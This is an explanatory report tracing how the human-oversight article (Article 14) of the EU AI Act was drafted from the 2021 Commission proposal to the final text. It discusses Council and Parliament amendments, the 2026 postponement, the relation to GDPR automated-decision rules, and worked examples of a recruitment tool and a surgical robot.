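# How the human oversight article of the EU AI Act was drafted, from the 2021 proposal to the final text

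## What Article 14 requires and how it became law

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans some practices, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, which includes being able to follow what a system does, set its output aside and stop it. The European Commission proposed the article in April 2021, and lawmakers reworded much of it before the final Act was published in July 2024.

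### Terms used in the article

A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, applies whether or not the provider charges money. A deployer, which the Commission and the Council at first called the "user", is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority in a professional capacity. If a company sells software that ranks job applicants, it is the provider, and an employer that runs the software is the deployer. A recruiter whom the employer assigns to check the rankings is the overseer, this report's term for the natural person (a human being, not a company or an agency) "to whom human oversight is assigned". An organisation that builds a system for its own use is both provider and deployer.

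An AI system can count as high-risk by either of two routes. European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025) calls the first the product safety route. It covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party safety assessment. Annex I of the Act lists the relevant product laws. Legal 500's note for businesses, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), gives medical devices, toys and lifts as examples. The second route covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring, education, law enforcement and migration. A system with a listed use can fall outside the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, but its provider must document that assessment.

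The Act's recitals are numbered paragraphs before the articles in which the legislature explains its reasoning. A recital imposes no duty on its own. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the Act's 2026 amendments, points out that courts and authorities nevertheless read the articles in light of the recitals. Recital 73 of the final Act deals with human oversight.

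### The five paragraphs

The current wording is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a page of its online edition of the Act.

Paragraph 1 requires high-risk systems to be designed, including their interfaces, so that natural persons can oversee them effectively for as long as they are in use.

Under paragraph 2, the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when the system is used as the provider intended and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. This applies particularly to risks that persist even after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy.

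Under paragraph 3, the amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Oversight can take either or both of two forms: safeguards that the provider builds into the system before it goes on the market, when technically feasible, and steps that the provider identifies for the deployer to carry out.

Paragraph 4 is the longest. The system must reach the deployer in a state that enables overseers to do certain things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

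- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations properly, and monitor its operation well enough to detect and address malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely, or rely too much, on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

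Paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification systems, which identify people, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other bodily data with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

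### How an EU regulation passes

A regulation applies in every member state without needing national laws to put it into effect. The Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposal. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, where ministers of the member states sit, must then agree on one text.

Each institution first works out its own position. In the Council, a working party of national officials goes through the proposal. The member state that holds the Council's rotating six-month Presidency chairs the meetings and writes compromise texts, known as Presidency drafts. When the officials have settled on a version, it goes to Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors in Brussels, and then to the ministers, who adopt it as the Council's "general approach". In Parliament, one or more committees prepare amendments to the Commission's proposal, led by a member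 called the rapporteur, and the full chamber votes on them.

The general approach and Parliament's amendments are negotiating mandates with no legal force. They are used in the trilogue, a series of closed meetings where negotiators for Parliament and the Council try to agree on a common text, with the Commission taking part. If they agree, Parliament and the Council must still formally adopt the text. Their presidents then sign it, and the EU publishes it in its Official Journal.

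### From the Commission's draft to the final Act

The European Commission presented its draft, COM(2021) 206, on 21 April 2021. The *Explanatory Memorandum* that introduces the draft includes human oversight among the requirements it describes as "strictly necessary to mitigate the risks to fundamental rights and safety". Article 14 already had its five paragraphs, in the same order as today.

Portugal held the Council Presidency at the time and opened the discussion in the telecommunications working party. Slovenia took over in July. On 12 October 2021 it asked the member states for written comments and drafting suggestions on Articles 1 to 29, which included Article 14. But the partial compromise text it presented on 30 November went only as far as Article 7, with Annexes I to III attached.

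France resumed the work at Article 8 in January 2022, and its Presidency draft of 13 January was the first to rework Article 14. The draft came with a short covering note to the other member states, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). This note is document 5293/22; other Council papers on the Act have the same title but different dates and numbers. By 17 June, France had also redrafted the remaining articles and put forward the first consolidated compromise text of the whole Act.

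The Czech Presidency, which covered the second half of 2022, held a policy debate on 5 July and used the results to draft a second compromise text. The working party discussed a third in late September and a fourth on 25 October and 8 November, and member states sent further written comments during this period. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) records that Coreper agreed unanimously on 18 November to send the resulting text to ministers without changes. This note, numbered 14954/22 and dated 25 November, submitted the text to ministers, who adopted it as the Council's general approach on 6 December 2022.

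Parliament took half a year longer. Its internal market and civil liberties committees handled the file jointly. The co-rapporteurs, Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian Liberal, published a draft report in April 2022. The full chamber adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the British Society for Computers and Law's report *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023). Parliament's text consists of the amendments adopted that day, of which 314 to 320 concern Article 14.

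The trilogue ended in a political deal in December 2023. Parliament approved the agreed text on 13 March 2024, before the institutions' lawyer-linguists had finished checking it, so it had to follow up in April with a corrigendum, a corrected version of the text. The Council gave its approval on 21 May. The Act was signed on 13 June 2024 and published on 12 July, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, dates its entry into force to 1 August 2024.

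### The surviving records

Besides the texts themselves, readers can use four kinds of document to work out why a clause of Article 14 changed.

Presidency notes are the most direct of these, because the chair sometimes gives a brief reason for a change. France reworked all of Articles 8 to 15 in January 2022 and explained its changes to Article 14 in two sentences. In the first, it said it had changed paragraph 4 to make clear that the provider bears the technical requirements and to keep those requirements from becoming "too excessive". In the second, it explained a single word added to paragraph 5. It added in a footnote that it had dealt with some of the comments about users in a new version of Article 29, which was to follow later. The Czech covering note of November 2022 mentions Article 14 only once, for additions that allow "more effective cooperation between providers and users".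 Neither note names the governments that had asked for a change.

The notes are also easy to misread in plain text, because Council of the European Union drafts of this kind show additions in bold and deletions struck through, and a plain-text copy loses both. In such a copy of the French draft, paragraph 4 opens with an ungrammatical sentence that combines the Commission's deleted words with their replacement. Elsewhere the problem is less obvious, and a reader can mistake a deleted phrase for current text. The safe method is to compare each Presidency draft with the Commission's draft.

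Member states' written comments fill part of the gap. They are evidence of what a government wanted, since it writes in its own name and often proposes exact wording. If that wording then appears in the next Presidency draft, the comment is a likely source, but another delegation may have made the same point aloud in the working party. Committee amendments in Parliament similarly carry the names of the members who tabled them, sometimes with a short justification, and they preserve ideas that failed. They do not show how the political groups then bargained over compromise versions.

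In the trilogue, negotiators use a four-column working table to set the Commission's proposal, Parliament's mandate and the Council's mandate side by side and enter the draft agreement. *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the table for the 2026 amendments to the Act, shows this layout and runs to 228 pages. A table like this shows which side's words went into the agreed text, but not why. If Parliament gave up a phrase in Article 14, the table would not show whether the Council had persuaded it or whether it had received something in exchange elsewhere in the Act.

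Parliament adopted its amendments six months after the Council had settled its position, so where the two texts share wording, Parliament may have borrowed it rather than arrived at it independently. Small differences between the March 2024 text and the published Act may come from the lawyer-linguists' edits rather than from a political decision.

### Where the article stands now

In 2026 the EU amended the Act for the first time, through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (an omnibus changes several laws at once). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), as the Omnibus is formally called, is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. It did not change the wording of Article 14. Its amendments follow the order of the Act's articles and go straight from Article 11 to Article 17. The European Commission's online edition,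 which follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, labels new and amended passages, and Article 14 has no such label.

The Omnibus delayed the high-risk requirements, including Article 14. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for regulated products. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 14 has been part of EU law since 2024, but no provider is legally required to comply with it before 2 December 2027.

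A high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Recital 39 of the Omnibus applies this rule to each type and model, not to each unit. A company that lawfully sells its first copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027 could then keep selling the same design for years without meeting Article 14. As an exception, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

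Some products may drop out of the article's reach altogether, or nearly so:

- The Omnibus narrows the notion of a safety component. AI that serves only convenience, performance optimisation or similar ends no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.
- Machinery moves out of the Act's direct scope. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.
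- For other regulated products, the Commission may limit the application of Articles 9 to 15, Article 14 included, where product law already gives equivalent or higher protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases.

The main official reason for the postponement was the lack of harmonised standards, the technical documents that translate the Act's requirements into engineering terms. If a provider follows such a standard, its system is presumed to comply. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, but the European standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and a second one in August. By October 2026, European Parliament Research counted one published standard, on quality management. The rest were still in development, so providers preparing for Article 14 had no harmonised standard on human oversight.

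## Whether a human must take or approve the decision

Article 14 does not require a person to take or approve each decision that a high-risk system produces. Paragraph 1 is a design rule that requires the provider only to make effective oversight possible. A deployer does not breach the article merely by letting the system issue thousands of decisions a day without anyone looking at most of them. Only paragraph 5, on biometric matches, forbids the deployer from acting on the output before people have confirmed it.

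The Commission made this choice in its draft of April 2021, and the negotiators barely changed it. Stricter options were available. A year earlier, the Commission had listed prior human approval as a possible form of oversight, and a committee of Parliament had called for AI that does not decide for people.

### What the Commission had to draw on

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of outside experts that the Commission had appointed, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The guidelines distinguish three models of oversight:

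- **Human-in-the-loop:** a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system.
- **Human-on-the-loop:** a person can intervene while the system is being designed, and monitors it in operation.
- **Human-in-command:** a person oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its wider social and legal effects, and decides when and how to use it. That includes deciding not to use it in a particular situation, or overriding what it decides.

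In a passage that *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces, the group wrote that human intervention in every decision cycle, as in the first model, is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". Its definition of that model also didn't require a human to approve each decision. Under the definition, a recruiter who could stop any rejection letter but lets them all go out is still in the loop.

The group saw oversight as one safeguard among several. In *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, Griesel and Matschak (2025) trace the documents that preceded the draft and note that the group thought intensive testing could make up for less supervision. Article 14(2) reflects a similar idea by directing oversight particularly at the risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

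In February 2020 the Commission endorsed the group's guidelines in its White Paper on AI, a consultation document that set out options for a future law. The White Paper gave four examples of how people could oversee a high-risk system. The last column of the table pairs each example with the closest wording in the final Act, based on a comparison of the texts.

| Form of oversight | The White Paper's example | Closest wording in Article 14 |
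|---|---|---|
| A person reviews and validates the output before it takes effect | Only a person may reject a claim for social security benefits | None, except for biometric matches (paragraph 5) |
| The output takes effect at once, and a person can review it afterwards | An AI system rejects a credit card application | Overseers can "reverse" an output (paragraph 4(d)) |
| A person monitors the system live and can intervene or deactivate it | A driverless car has a stop button | Overseers can monitor, intervene and halt (paragraph 4(a) and (e)) |
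| Designers limit what the system can do | A driverless car stops when poor visibility makes its sensors unreliable | The provider builds safeguards into the system (paragraph 3(a)) |

Griesel and Matschak consider all four forms of oversight highly intrusive, which they find unsurprising for systems already classed as high-risk. That description fits the first form better than the last, because a car that stops itself in fog does not need anyone to watch it. The Commission wrote that the right type and degree of oversight would depend on a system's intended use and its effects on people, and it did not propose prior approval for every high-risk system.

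On 20 October 2020, Parliament adopted a resolution on AI ethics by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions. It asked the Commission to propose a regulation whose first principle would be "human-centric, human-made and human-controlled" AI, according to the European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020). The committee report behind the resolution (European Parliament, 2020) went further in one phrase, calling for guarantees that these technologies serve people and do "not replace or decide for them".

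Read literally, that phrase rules out automated decisions altogether, but it appears in a long list of general principles. The report's more specific demand was that high-risk AI should allow people to regain control "when needed". This wording had been softened in committee. An earlier version, preserved in Statewatch's *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission*, covered all AI and would have let people regain control "at any time". Parltrack's *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2020/2012(INL)* lists an amendment from Voss, a German Christian Democrat, that replaced "at any time" with "when needed" and confined the sentence to high-risk AI. However, the law firm Burges Salmon, summarising Parliament's proposals, reported that designers of high-risk AI should allow for human oversight at any time. Both demands concern what people must be able to do, and Article 14 is much closer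 to them than to a ban on automated decisions.

The Commission itself took the strictest position, in a review it published alongside the draft Act. The review covered its Coordinated Plan on AI, a programme of joint action with the member states. Griesel and Matschak report that in the review the Commission ruled out AI as a stand-alone decision maker in law enforcement, migration and asylum. AI could supply leads or assessments, but a person should always make the final decision. The Commission likewise held that a doctor should decide whether and how to treat a patient. It put neither principle into Article 14, although many systems used in these fields are high-risk under the Act.

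### How the draft settled the question

In the first two paragraphs of its draft, the European Commission required that people be able to oversee a high-risk system and said the purpose was to reduce risk.

That purpose affects whether a human must approve the decision. The expert group and the White Paper had both tied oversight to human autonomy. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, point out that the Act does not expressly give autonomy as an aim of oversight and refers to risk instead. If the aim were autonomy, a decision about someone's life that no person took could be objectionable even if it was accurate. If the aim is to reduce risk, human approval must be justified by comparison with other safeguards, and a provider can argue that better testing or a later review would reduce risk more.

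The Commission gave only general reasons, describing the proposal in its explanatory memorandum as limited to the "minimum necessary requirements". A further possible reason can be inferred from the structure of the Act. A general duty to approve outputs would have fitted more naturally among the deployer's obligations, because Article 14 belongs to a set of requirements that the provider must satisfy before selling a system. A provider can install an approval screen but cannot make its customers read it. In the White Paper, the Commission had argued that each duty should fall on whoever is best placed to deal with the risk, and had observed that developers may have limited control once a system is in use.

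### The comparison with Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, already gave people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

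Article 22 protects the person affected by a decision, and its application depends on whether a human was involved. Article 14 regulates the product, which must be designed so that a human could be involved. Article 22 applies only where an organisation processes personal data about the individual, so it does not cover an AI component that controls a machine. Article 14 covers such components if they are high-risk, but does not give the people affected a right to a human decision.

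A nominal human role does not satisfy the GDPR. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, said the reviewer must have "the authority and competence to change the decision", or the review is a "token gesture" (quoted by Corrêa and colleagues). In December 2023, the month the trilogue ended, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. The Court held that the score itself can be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. A case can therefore fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a bank employee signs the refusal.

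### For and against a mandatory human decision

Corrêa and colleagues collect three arguments from the literature for having a person decide, and not all of them concern accuracy. A person may catch errors and biases that the system has missed. A person can also bear responsibility, which a machine cannot, so someone harmed by a decision has somebody to hold to account. The third argument is about empathy, which they illustrate with a teacher who asks a failing student what is wrong and learns of an undiagnosed illness, or of younger siblings to look after. An automated assessment applying fixed standards would penalise the student.

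The last two arguments are hard to satisfy if a human is only able to intervene. The power to override the student's mark does not help the student if nobody looks at the case, whereas a duty to decide, or at least to review, requires someone to look at it.

EU law imposes such a duty in some fields. Airlines pass booking data, known as passenger name records, to the authorities, and a person must individually review any automated match before the authorities act on it. The Court of Justice examined this system in 2022, and Corrêa and colleagues note that it required member states to give the reviewing officers "clear and precise rules". So a human check on every match is workable where the law limits it to one kind of decision and specifies what the reviewers should look for.

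The expert group replied that intervention in every cycle is often neither possible nor desirable. This argument is strongest for systems that act physically. An AI safety component in a lift may have to respond before anyone could read its output, let alone approve it. Article 14 covers such components as well as software for recruitment and asylum, and a rule requiring prior approval for all high-risk systems would make the components useless. Griesel and Matschak point out that many applications exist to save money by deciding autonomously, and that heavy supervision reduces the saving.

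The reply is weaker for decisions about individuals. The group was writing about AI in general, including systems whose single outputs matter little. In the same part of its guidelines, it called the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects "key" to user autonomy. It therefore did not argue that human decisions are undesirable in a case like the refusal of benefits, which the White Paper used to illustrate prior approval.

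A more serious objection is that approval may not work. According to Corrêa and colleagues, reviewers often lack the time, training or formal authority to overrule the system, and they cite research showing that even reviewers who have all three can be poor at spotting its errors. People use these systems for tasks that machines do better, such as finding patterns in large amounts of data, and then expect a person to check the result. Under those conditions, a mandatory signature adds cost and provides someone to blame without making the decision much safer. Corrêa and colleagues still regard oversight as a crucial part of AI governance, but their evidence counts against treating approval as a safeguard in itself. It counts equally against Article 14, because an overseer who misses errors when required to check is unlikely to find more when checking is optional.

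The European Commission's memorandum described the Act as complementing the GDPR and leaving it intact. On that view, Article 14 did not need to repeat Article 22 of the GDPR and could focus on ensuring that a person who steps in has the means to change something. But where one of the GDPR's exceptions applies, neither article requires a person to approve the decision before it takes effect.

### The Council kept both paragraphs

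The Council's text of December 2022 kept the Commission's wording of paragraphs 1 and 2. Griesel and Matschak count four Presidency drafts in 2022 that dealt with human oversight, two French and two Czech. The French covering note of January 2022 does not discuss either paragraph.

Belgium and Portugal had both brought up automated decisions. In comments due in October 2021, Belgium raised the Act's fit with the GDPR and described Article 22 of the GDPR as "also important" (Council of the EU, 2021). In another Council paper (Council of the EU, 2021), Portugal asked for transparency rules on automatic systems that decide on matters such as credit, social benefits and insurance. Those rules would not have changed who takes the decision.

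After the Council adopted its text and before Parliament adopted its own, the three institutions signed a joint declaration on digital rights. Griesel and Matschak summarise it as saying that human oversight should extend to all outcomes that affect people's safety and fundamental rights, subject to proportionate measures. The declaration is a political commitment without legal force, and it too refers to monitoring outcomes rather than approving them.

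### What Parliament tried to add

Parliament rewrote both paragraphs in June 2023, in amendments published in the Official Journal the following January (European Parliament, 2024). The amendments would have changed paragraph 1 more than it first appears.

Parliament's Amendment 314 deleted "can" from the Commission's phrase "can be effectively overseen", leaving "be effectively overseen". Read literally, the amended text would have required providers to design for oversight that actually takes place, rather than only make it possible, but it would not have required a human to approve decisions. The awkward grammar means the deletion may have been a drafting error. The final Act restores "can", and no reason for this has been published.

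The same amendment added that oversight should be proportionate to the risks, that overseers should have AI literacy, support and authority, and that all this should "allow for thorough investigation after an incident". The last phrase would have extended oversight beyond the moment of use. An overseer who has to help reconstruct what went wrong needs access to records and time to study them, as well as a way to stop the system. But Parliament put the phrase in the sentence about overseers' skills and powers, so it was unclear whether the provider had to design the system for investigations or the deployer had to equip its staff for them.

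Other parts of the European Commission's proposal already dealt with incidents. They required high-risk systems to keep logs and providers to have procedures for reporting serious incidents. The European Parliament wanted to strengthen these rules by requiring providers to keep logs for at least six months (amendment 356) and, when correcting a system that does not comply with the Act, to investigate the causes with the deployer where applicable (amendment 358).

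Article 14 of the final Act does not include the incident wording, but the idea remains in other articles. Article 20 requires a provider that learns its system poses a risk to investigate the causes immediately, together with the deployer that reported it, where applicable. Article 73 requires the provider to investigate a serious incident after reporting it. Negotiators may therefore have thought the phrase in Article 14 redundant, though this is an inference. The final Act does not include Parliament's link between the overseer's role and the later investigation.

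Amendment 315 made two additions to paragraph 2. The first listed the environment alongside health, safety and fundamental rights as something oversight should protect. Parliament added the environment in many places, including the Act's opening recital and the rules on instructions for use, so the addition reflects a general policy more than a particular view of overseers. It would still have required someone overseeing an AI component in a gas network, for example, to consider emissions that endanger no one nearby. The final paragraph 2 omits the environment, though Article 1 includes environmental protection among the Act's aims.

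The second addition came closest to the question of who decides. Parliament wanted oversight to address risks in particular "where decisions based solely on automated processing" have legal or otherwise significant effects on people or groups. The wording closely follows Article 22 of the GDPR, with groups added. But Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions, whereas Parliament assumed in amendment 315 that deployers would make them and told overseers to pay them special attention. Parliament thus never proposed in Article 14 a general duty to have a person approve the output.

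This addition was not adopted either. Paragraph 2, as the European Commission now publishes it, differs from the 2021 draft only in style, with changes such as "aim to prevent" for "aim at preventing" and "despite" for "notwithstanding". These look like the work of lawyer-linguists. Article 86 of the final Act does use wording similar to the GDPR's. It gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer takes certain significant decisions based on a high-risk system's output, but it does not entitle them to have a person take the decision.

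### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose an employer receives 300 applications for one post. It uses a high-risk tool that scores each application, invites the top 20 people to an interview and rejects the other 280.

Under the White Paper's prior-approval option, no invitation or rejection takes effect until a recruiter has reviewed and validated it. At three minutes each, reviewing 300 applications takes 15 hours. At that pace, the recruiter might notice that the tool has marked down a candidate for a two-year gap spent caring for a parent, and move that candidate up the list. At fifteen seconds each, the work takes 75 minutes, and the recruiter is probably approving the ranking without reviewing much of it. Requiring a person to act on every file therefore doesn't guarantee a careful review.

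Article 14 requires the provider to supply a tool that lets the recruiter interpret and override its scores, and decide not to use it for a particular candidate or post. The article does not prescribe an approval step, but the provider may conclude that the risks call for one and specify it for the employer to carry out. If the provider has met the requirements by other means, the tool can send all 280 rejections overnight without infringing Article 14, and nobody may ever notice the candidate with the two-year gap.

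The employer must still comply with the GDPR, whose Recital 71 gives online recruitment without any human intervention as an example of a solely automated decision. To send the rejections automatically, the employer needs one of the three exceptions. If it relies on contract or consent, a rejected candidate can ask for a person to review the case. These rules may apply even if a recruiter clicks through the list. If the Court's reasoning about credit scores extends to rankings, a ranking that the recruiter relies on heavily could itself be the automated decision. The override function that Article 14 requires would then help the candidate, because the person reviewing the case needs a working way to change the result.

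## How much oversight is enough

The final Act gives providers no number or checklist for deciding how much oversight a system needs. Paragraph 3 of Article 14 requires measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", criteria that came from Parliament. Paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be able to do, but requires it only "as appropriate and proportionate", a phrase that came from the Council.

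### How "proportionate" entered the text

Under the Commission's draft, oversight measures had to enable overseers to do five things "as appropriate to the circumstances". Article 8 also required providers to consider a system's intended purpose and its risk management when meeting the high-risk requirements. So the draft left room for judgement, but Article 14 did not use the word "proportionate" or list factors for deciding what was appropriate.

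Several governments commented on this in autumn 2021. In comments circulated on 3 November as the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Denmark supported "appropriate and proportionate involvement of human oversight" but said it was unclear how providers and users could comply. It wanted obligations throughout the Act to depend on the level of possible harm.

*Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021) compiles comments from 17 member states. Malta welcomed human oversight but asked for "more balanced terms", because it thought having to demonstrate authority and competence could be somewhat disproportionate. Portugal wrote that oversight varies with the deployment scenario and the nature of the risks. Poland, by contrast, wanted Article 14 to cover all AI systems, not only high-risk ones, to protect consumers.

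France added the words "and proportionate" to paragraph 4 in its Presidency draft of 13 January 2022. This matched the aim, stated in its Council of the European Union covering note, that the requirements be "not too excessive". Denmark had used the same pair of adjectives in its comments ten weeks earlier. Those comments are a likely source, although the pairing is common in EU legislation.

France loosened other requirements in the same draft. The Commission had required training data to be "free of errors", which France qualified with "to the best extent possible". In Article 9, on risk management, France added that providers should seek "an appropriate balance" in meeting the requirements, because some of them, such as accuracy and robustness, could conflict. The change to Article 14 therefore looks like part of a general effort to make the chapter workable, rather than a response to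 a problem specific to oversight.

The Council of the European Union kept France's phrase in its December 2022 text. According to the Council note submitting this text to ministers, many of the high-risk requirements had become more technically feasible and less burdensome. The note's examples are data quality and paperwork for small companies, and it contains no separate reason for the wording on oversight.

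### What Parliament copied and what it added

Commentators sometimes credit Parliament with introducing proportionality. Griesel and Matschak call it the core element of Parliament's proposal. They left the Presidency drafts out of their comparison on the grounds that Parliament had taken up most of the changes, which makes it look as though the changes began there. A footnote in their own article acknowledges that the Council's mandate already contained the wording of paragraph 4. The dates settle the order:

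| Date | Text | Paragraph 4 | Elsewhere in Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission's draft | "as appropriate to the circumstances" | No criteria for the amount of oversight |
| 13 January 2022 | French Presidency draft | "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances" | No criteria |
| 6 December 2022 | Council's text | Same as the French draft | No criteria |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament's text | Same as the Council's text | Paragraph 1: proportionate to the risks; paragraph 3: risks, level of automation and context |
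| 13 June 2024 | Final Act | "as appropriate and proportionate" | Paragraph 3: commensurate with risks, level of autonomy and context of use |

Parliament adopted its position 17 months after the French draft. Even the co-rapporteurs' draft report of April 2022 came three months after it.

Parliament's amendment 317 replaced the opening words of paragraph 4 with a 41-word passage identical to the Council's, including France's "and proportionate" and the shift of the duty to the provider. A grammatical error also suggests copying. In the Commission's draft, the sentence before the list of abilities ended in "to do the following", so each ability could begin with a bare verb such as "remain aware". The Council dropped that ending and put "to" before each verb. Parliament took the Council's opening but kept the Commission's bare verbs, so its paragraph 4 provides, in effect, that overseers are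 enabled remain aware of automation bias. Someone drafting the whole paragraph afresh would probably not have made that error. In amendment 316, Parliament also repeated a smaller French change, from "measures" to "types of measures".

Parliament proposed tying the amount of oversight to named criteria. Amendment 314 would have made oversight under paragraph 1 "proportionate to the risks associated with those systems". Amendment 316 added to paragraph 3 that oversight must take into account the specific risks, the level of automation and the context. The Commission's White Paper had already linked oversight to a system's use and effects, and Portugal had made a similar point in its comments, but the Council had not written any such criteria into Article 14.

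The negotiators kept the criteria and moved them all to paragraph 3. Under Parliament's paragraph 1, a provider could have argued that a less risky system needed less effective oversight. The final paragraph 1 requires every high-risk system to allow effective oversight, without that qualifier, and the criteria apply to the measures a provider uses to achieve it.

The negotiators also replaced "take into account" with "commensurate with". This is probably stricter, because a provider can take a risk into account and still choose measures too weak to match it. "Level of automation" became "level of autonomy", a term that also appears in the Act's definition of an AI system. No published record explains either change. The words "to the circumstances" were still in the provisional agreement that Griesel and Matschak analysed, but they are missing from paragraph 4 of the published Act. The lawyer-linguists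 may have cut them as superfluous, though that is an inference.

France wanted to stop the requirements from becoming excessive, so its phrase mainly helps a provider who wants to do less. Parliament's criteria in paragraph 3 can also require a provider to do more, for example when an update allows a system to act without waiting for a person.

### Built-in measures and measures for the deployer

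Under paragraph 3, the provider can build measures into the system "when technically feasible", identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Built-in measures include a screen that explains a score and a limit that the system cannot exceed. A software company might also tell employers who deploy its system to have a recruiter read some of the rejected applications.

Read alone, paragraph 3 would let the provider leave all oversight measures to the deployer even if a built-in safeguard were feasible. Article 9 makes that harder to defend, because it requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as they can and to use other controls for the risks that remain. The words "when technically feasible" apply only to built-in measures, so a provider that cannot build a safeguard into the product still has to consider what the deployer could do instead.

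Whichever type it chooses, the provider makes the first decision about how much oversight is enough. It must put its assessment of the necessary oversight measures in the technical documentation and describe the measures in the instructions for use. Griesel and Matschak point out that if the provider picks the wrong measures or builds them badly, this directly weakens the deployer's ability to oversee the system. Yet Article 9 requires the provider only to give "due consideration" to the knowledge and training it can expect of the deployer. Griesel and Matschak regard that duty as easy to meet, since the provider apparently does not have to investigate who its customers are.

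Portugal had proposed a third type of measure, which users would identify for themselves. In its comments in *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)*, it suggested that these measures should include at least training for decision-makers, registration requirements and clear reviews after the event. It argued that a supervisor's awareness of possible bias is not enough, and that an organisation should also be able to show that its staff did not rely too heavily on the system when making decisions.

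Under this proposal, the organisation that knows its own staff and caseload would have had a say in how much oversight was enough. France did not add the third type of measure to Article 14 and did not say whether Portugal's suggestion was among the comments it had moved to Article 29. In paragraph 3 of the final Article 14, the provider still identifies both types of measure.

### The criticism that the criteria are undefined

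The Act does not explain what "appropriate", "proportionate" or "context" mean here, and it has no scale for measuring autonomy. Griesel and Matschak criticise both gaps and call it "more than questionable" whether such a flexible rule suits a high-risk environment. Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, so in their view the provider has limited leeway and oversight must generally be demanding.

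Under that argument, a provider cannot justify minimal oversight by saying that its system is harmless, because a harmless system would not be in the high-risk class. But the argument does not establish how much oversight a particular system needs. The class includes very different systems, such as lift components and credit scoring, whose overseers would need different tools and different amounts of time.

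Early on, Portugal and Finland both wanted the oversight requirement clarified. In 2021 Portugal recommended defining "effective human oversight" and the specific results that Article 14 was meant to achieve, but it did not draft a definition. It complained that similar phrases in Article 13, on transparency, would give companies wide discretion in evaluating their own systems. On Article 15, it asked whether 90% or 70% accuracy was appropriate, and recommended best practices and standards to settle such questions.

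One alternative was to write rules for particular sectors. Griesel and Matschak cite the European Law Institute, an association of legal scholars and practitioners, which had called for "specific rules on frequency, scope or human involvement in certain sectors". Such rules could have set how often a recruiter must check rejected applications, for example. But writing them for every use on the high-risk list would have taken years, and legislators would have had to revise them as the technology changed.

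A less burdensome option was to name the risks that a provider must examine. The Commission did this in its 2021 proposal on platform work, which covers jobs such as app-based delivery. Platforms would have to evaluate how their automated systems affect workers' safety and health, including accident, psychosocial and ergonomic risks. Griesel and Matschak suggest this as a model for other high-risk uses.

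Technical standards could supply the missing scale for autonomy. Griesel and Matschak describe a draft of ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI concepts. Its scale runs from no automation, through a level at which an outside agent stands ready to take over, to systems that can change their own goals or area of use without outside intervention. Griesel and Matschak find this scale more useful than the expert group's three models of oversight, but warn that one standard may not suit every field and that a system may change level as it learns.

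Such a scale would also cover only one of the three criteria. A tool that only recommends which applicants to reject ranks low on autonomy, but if recruiters follow its advice without checking, it can do as much harm as one that sends the rejections itself.

### A surgical robot and a recruitment filter

Suppose a robotic arm trims bone for a knee implant. The surgeon approves a plan, and an AI component then steers the cutter, correcting its position a hundred times a second. The risk is permanent injury. The arm has little autonomy over the goal but a great deal over each movement. The context is a trained surgeon watching one patient.

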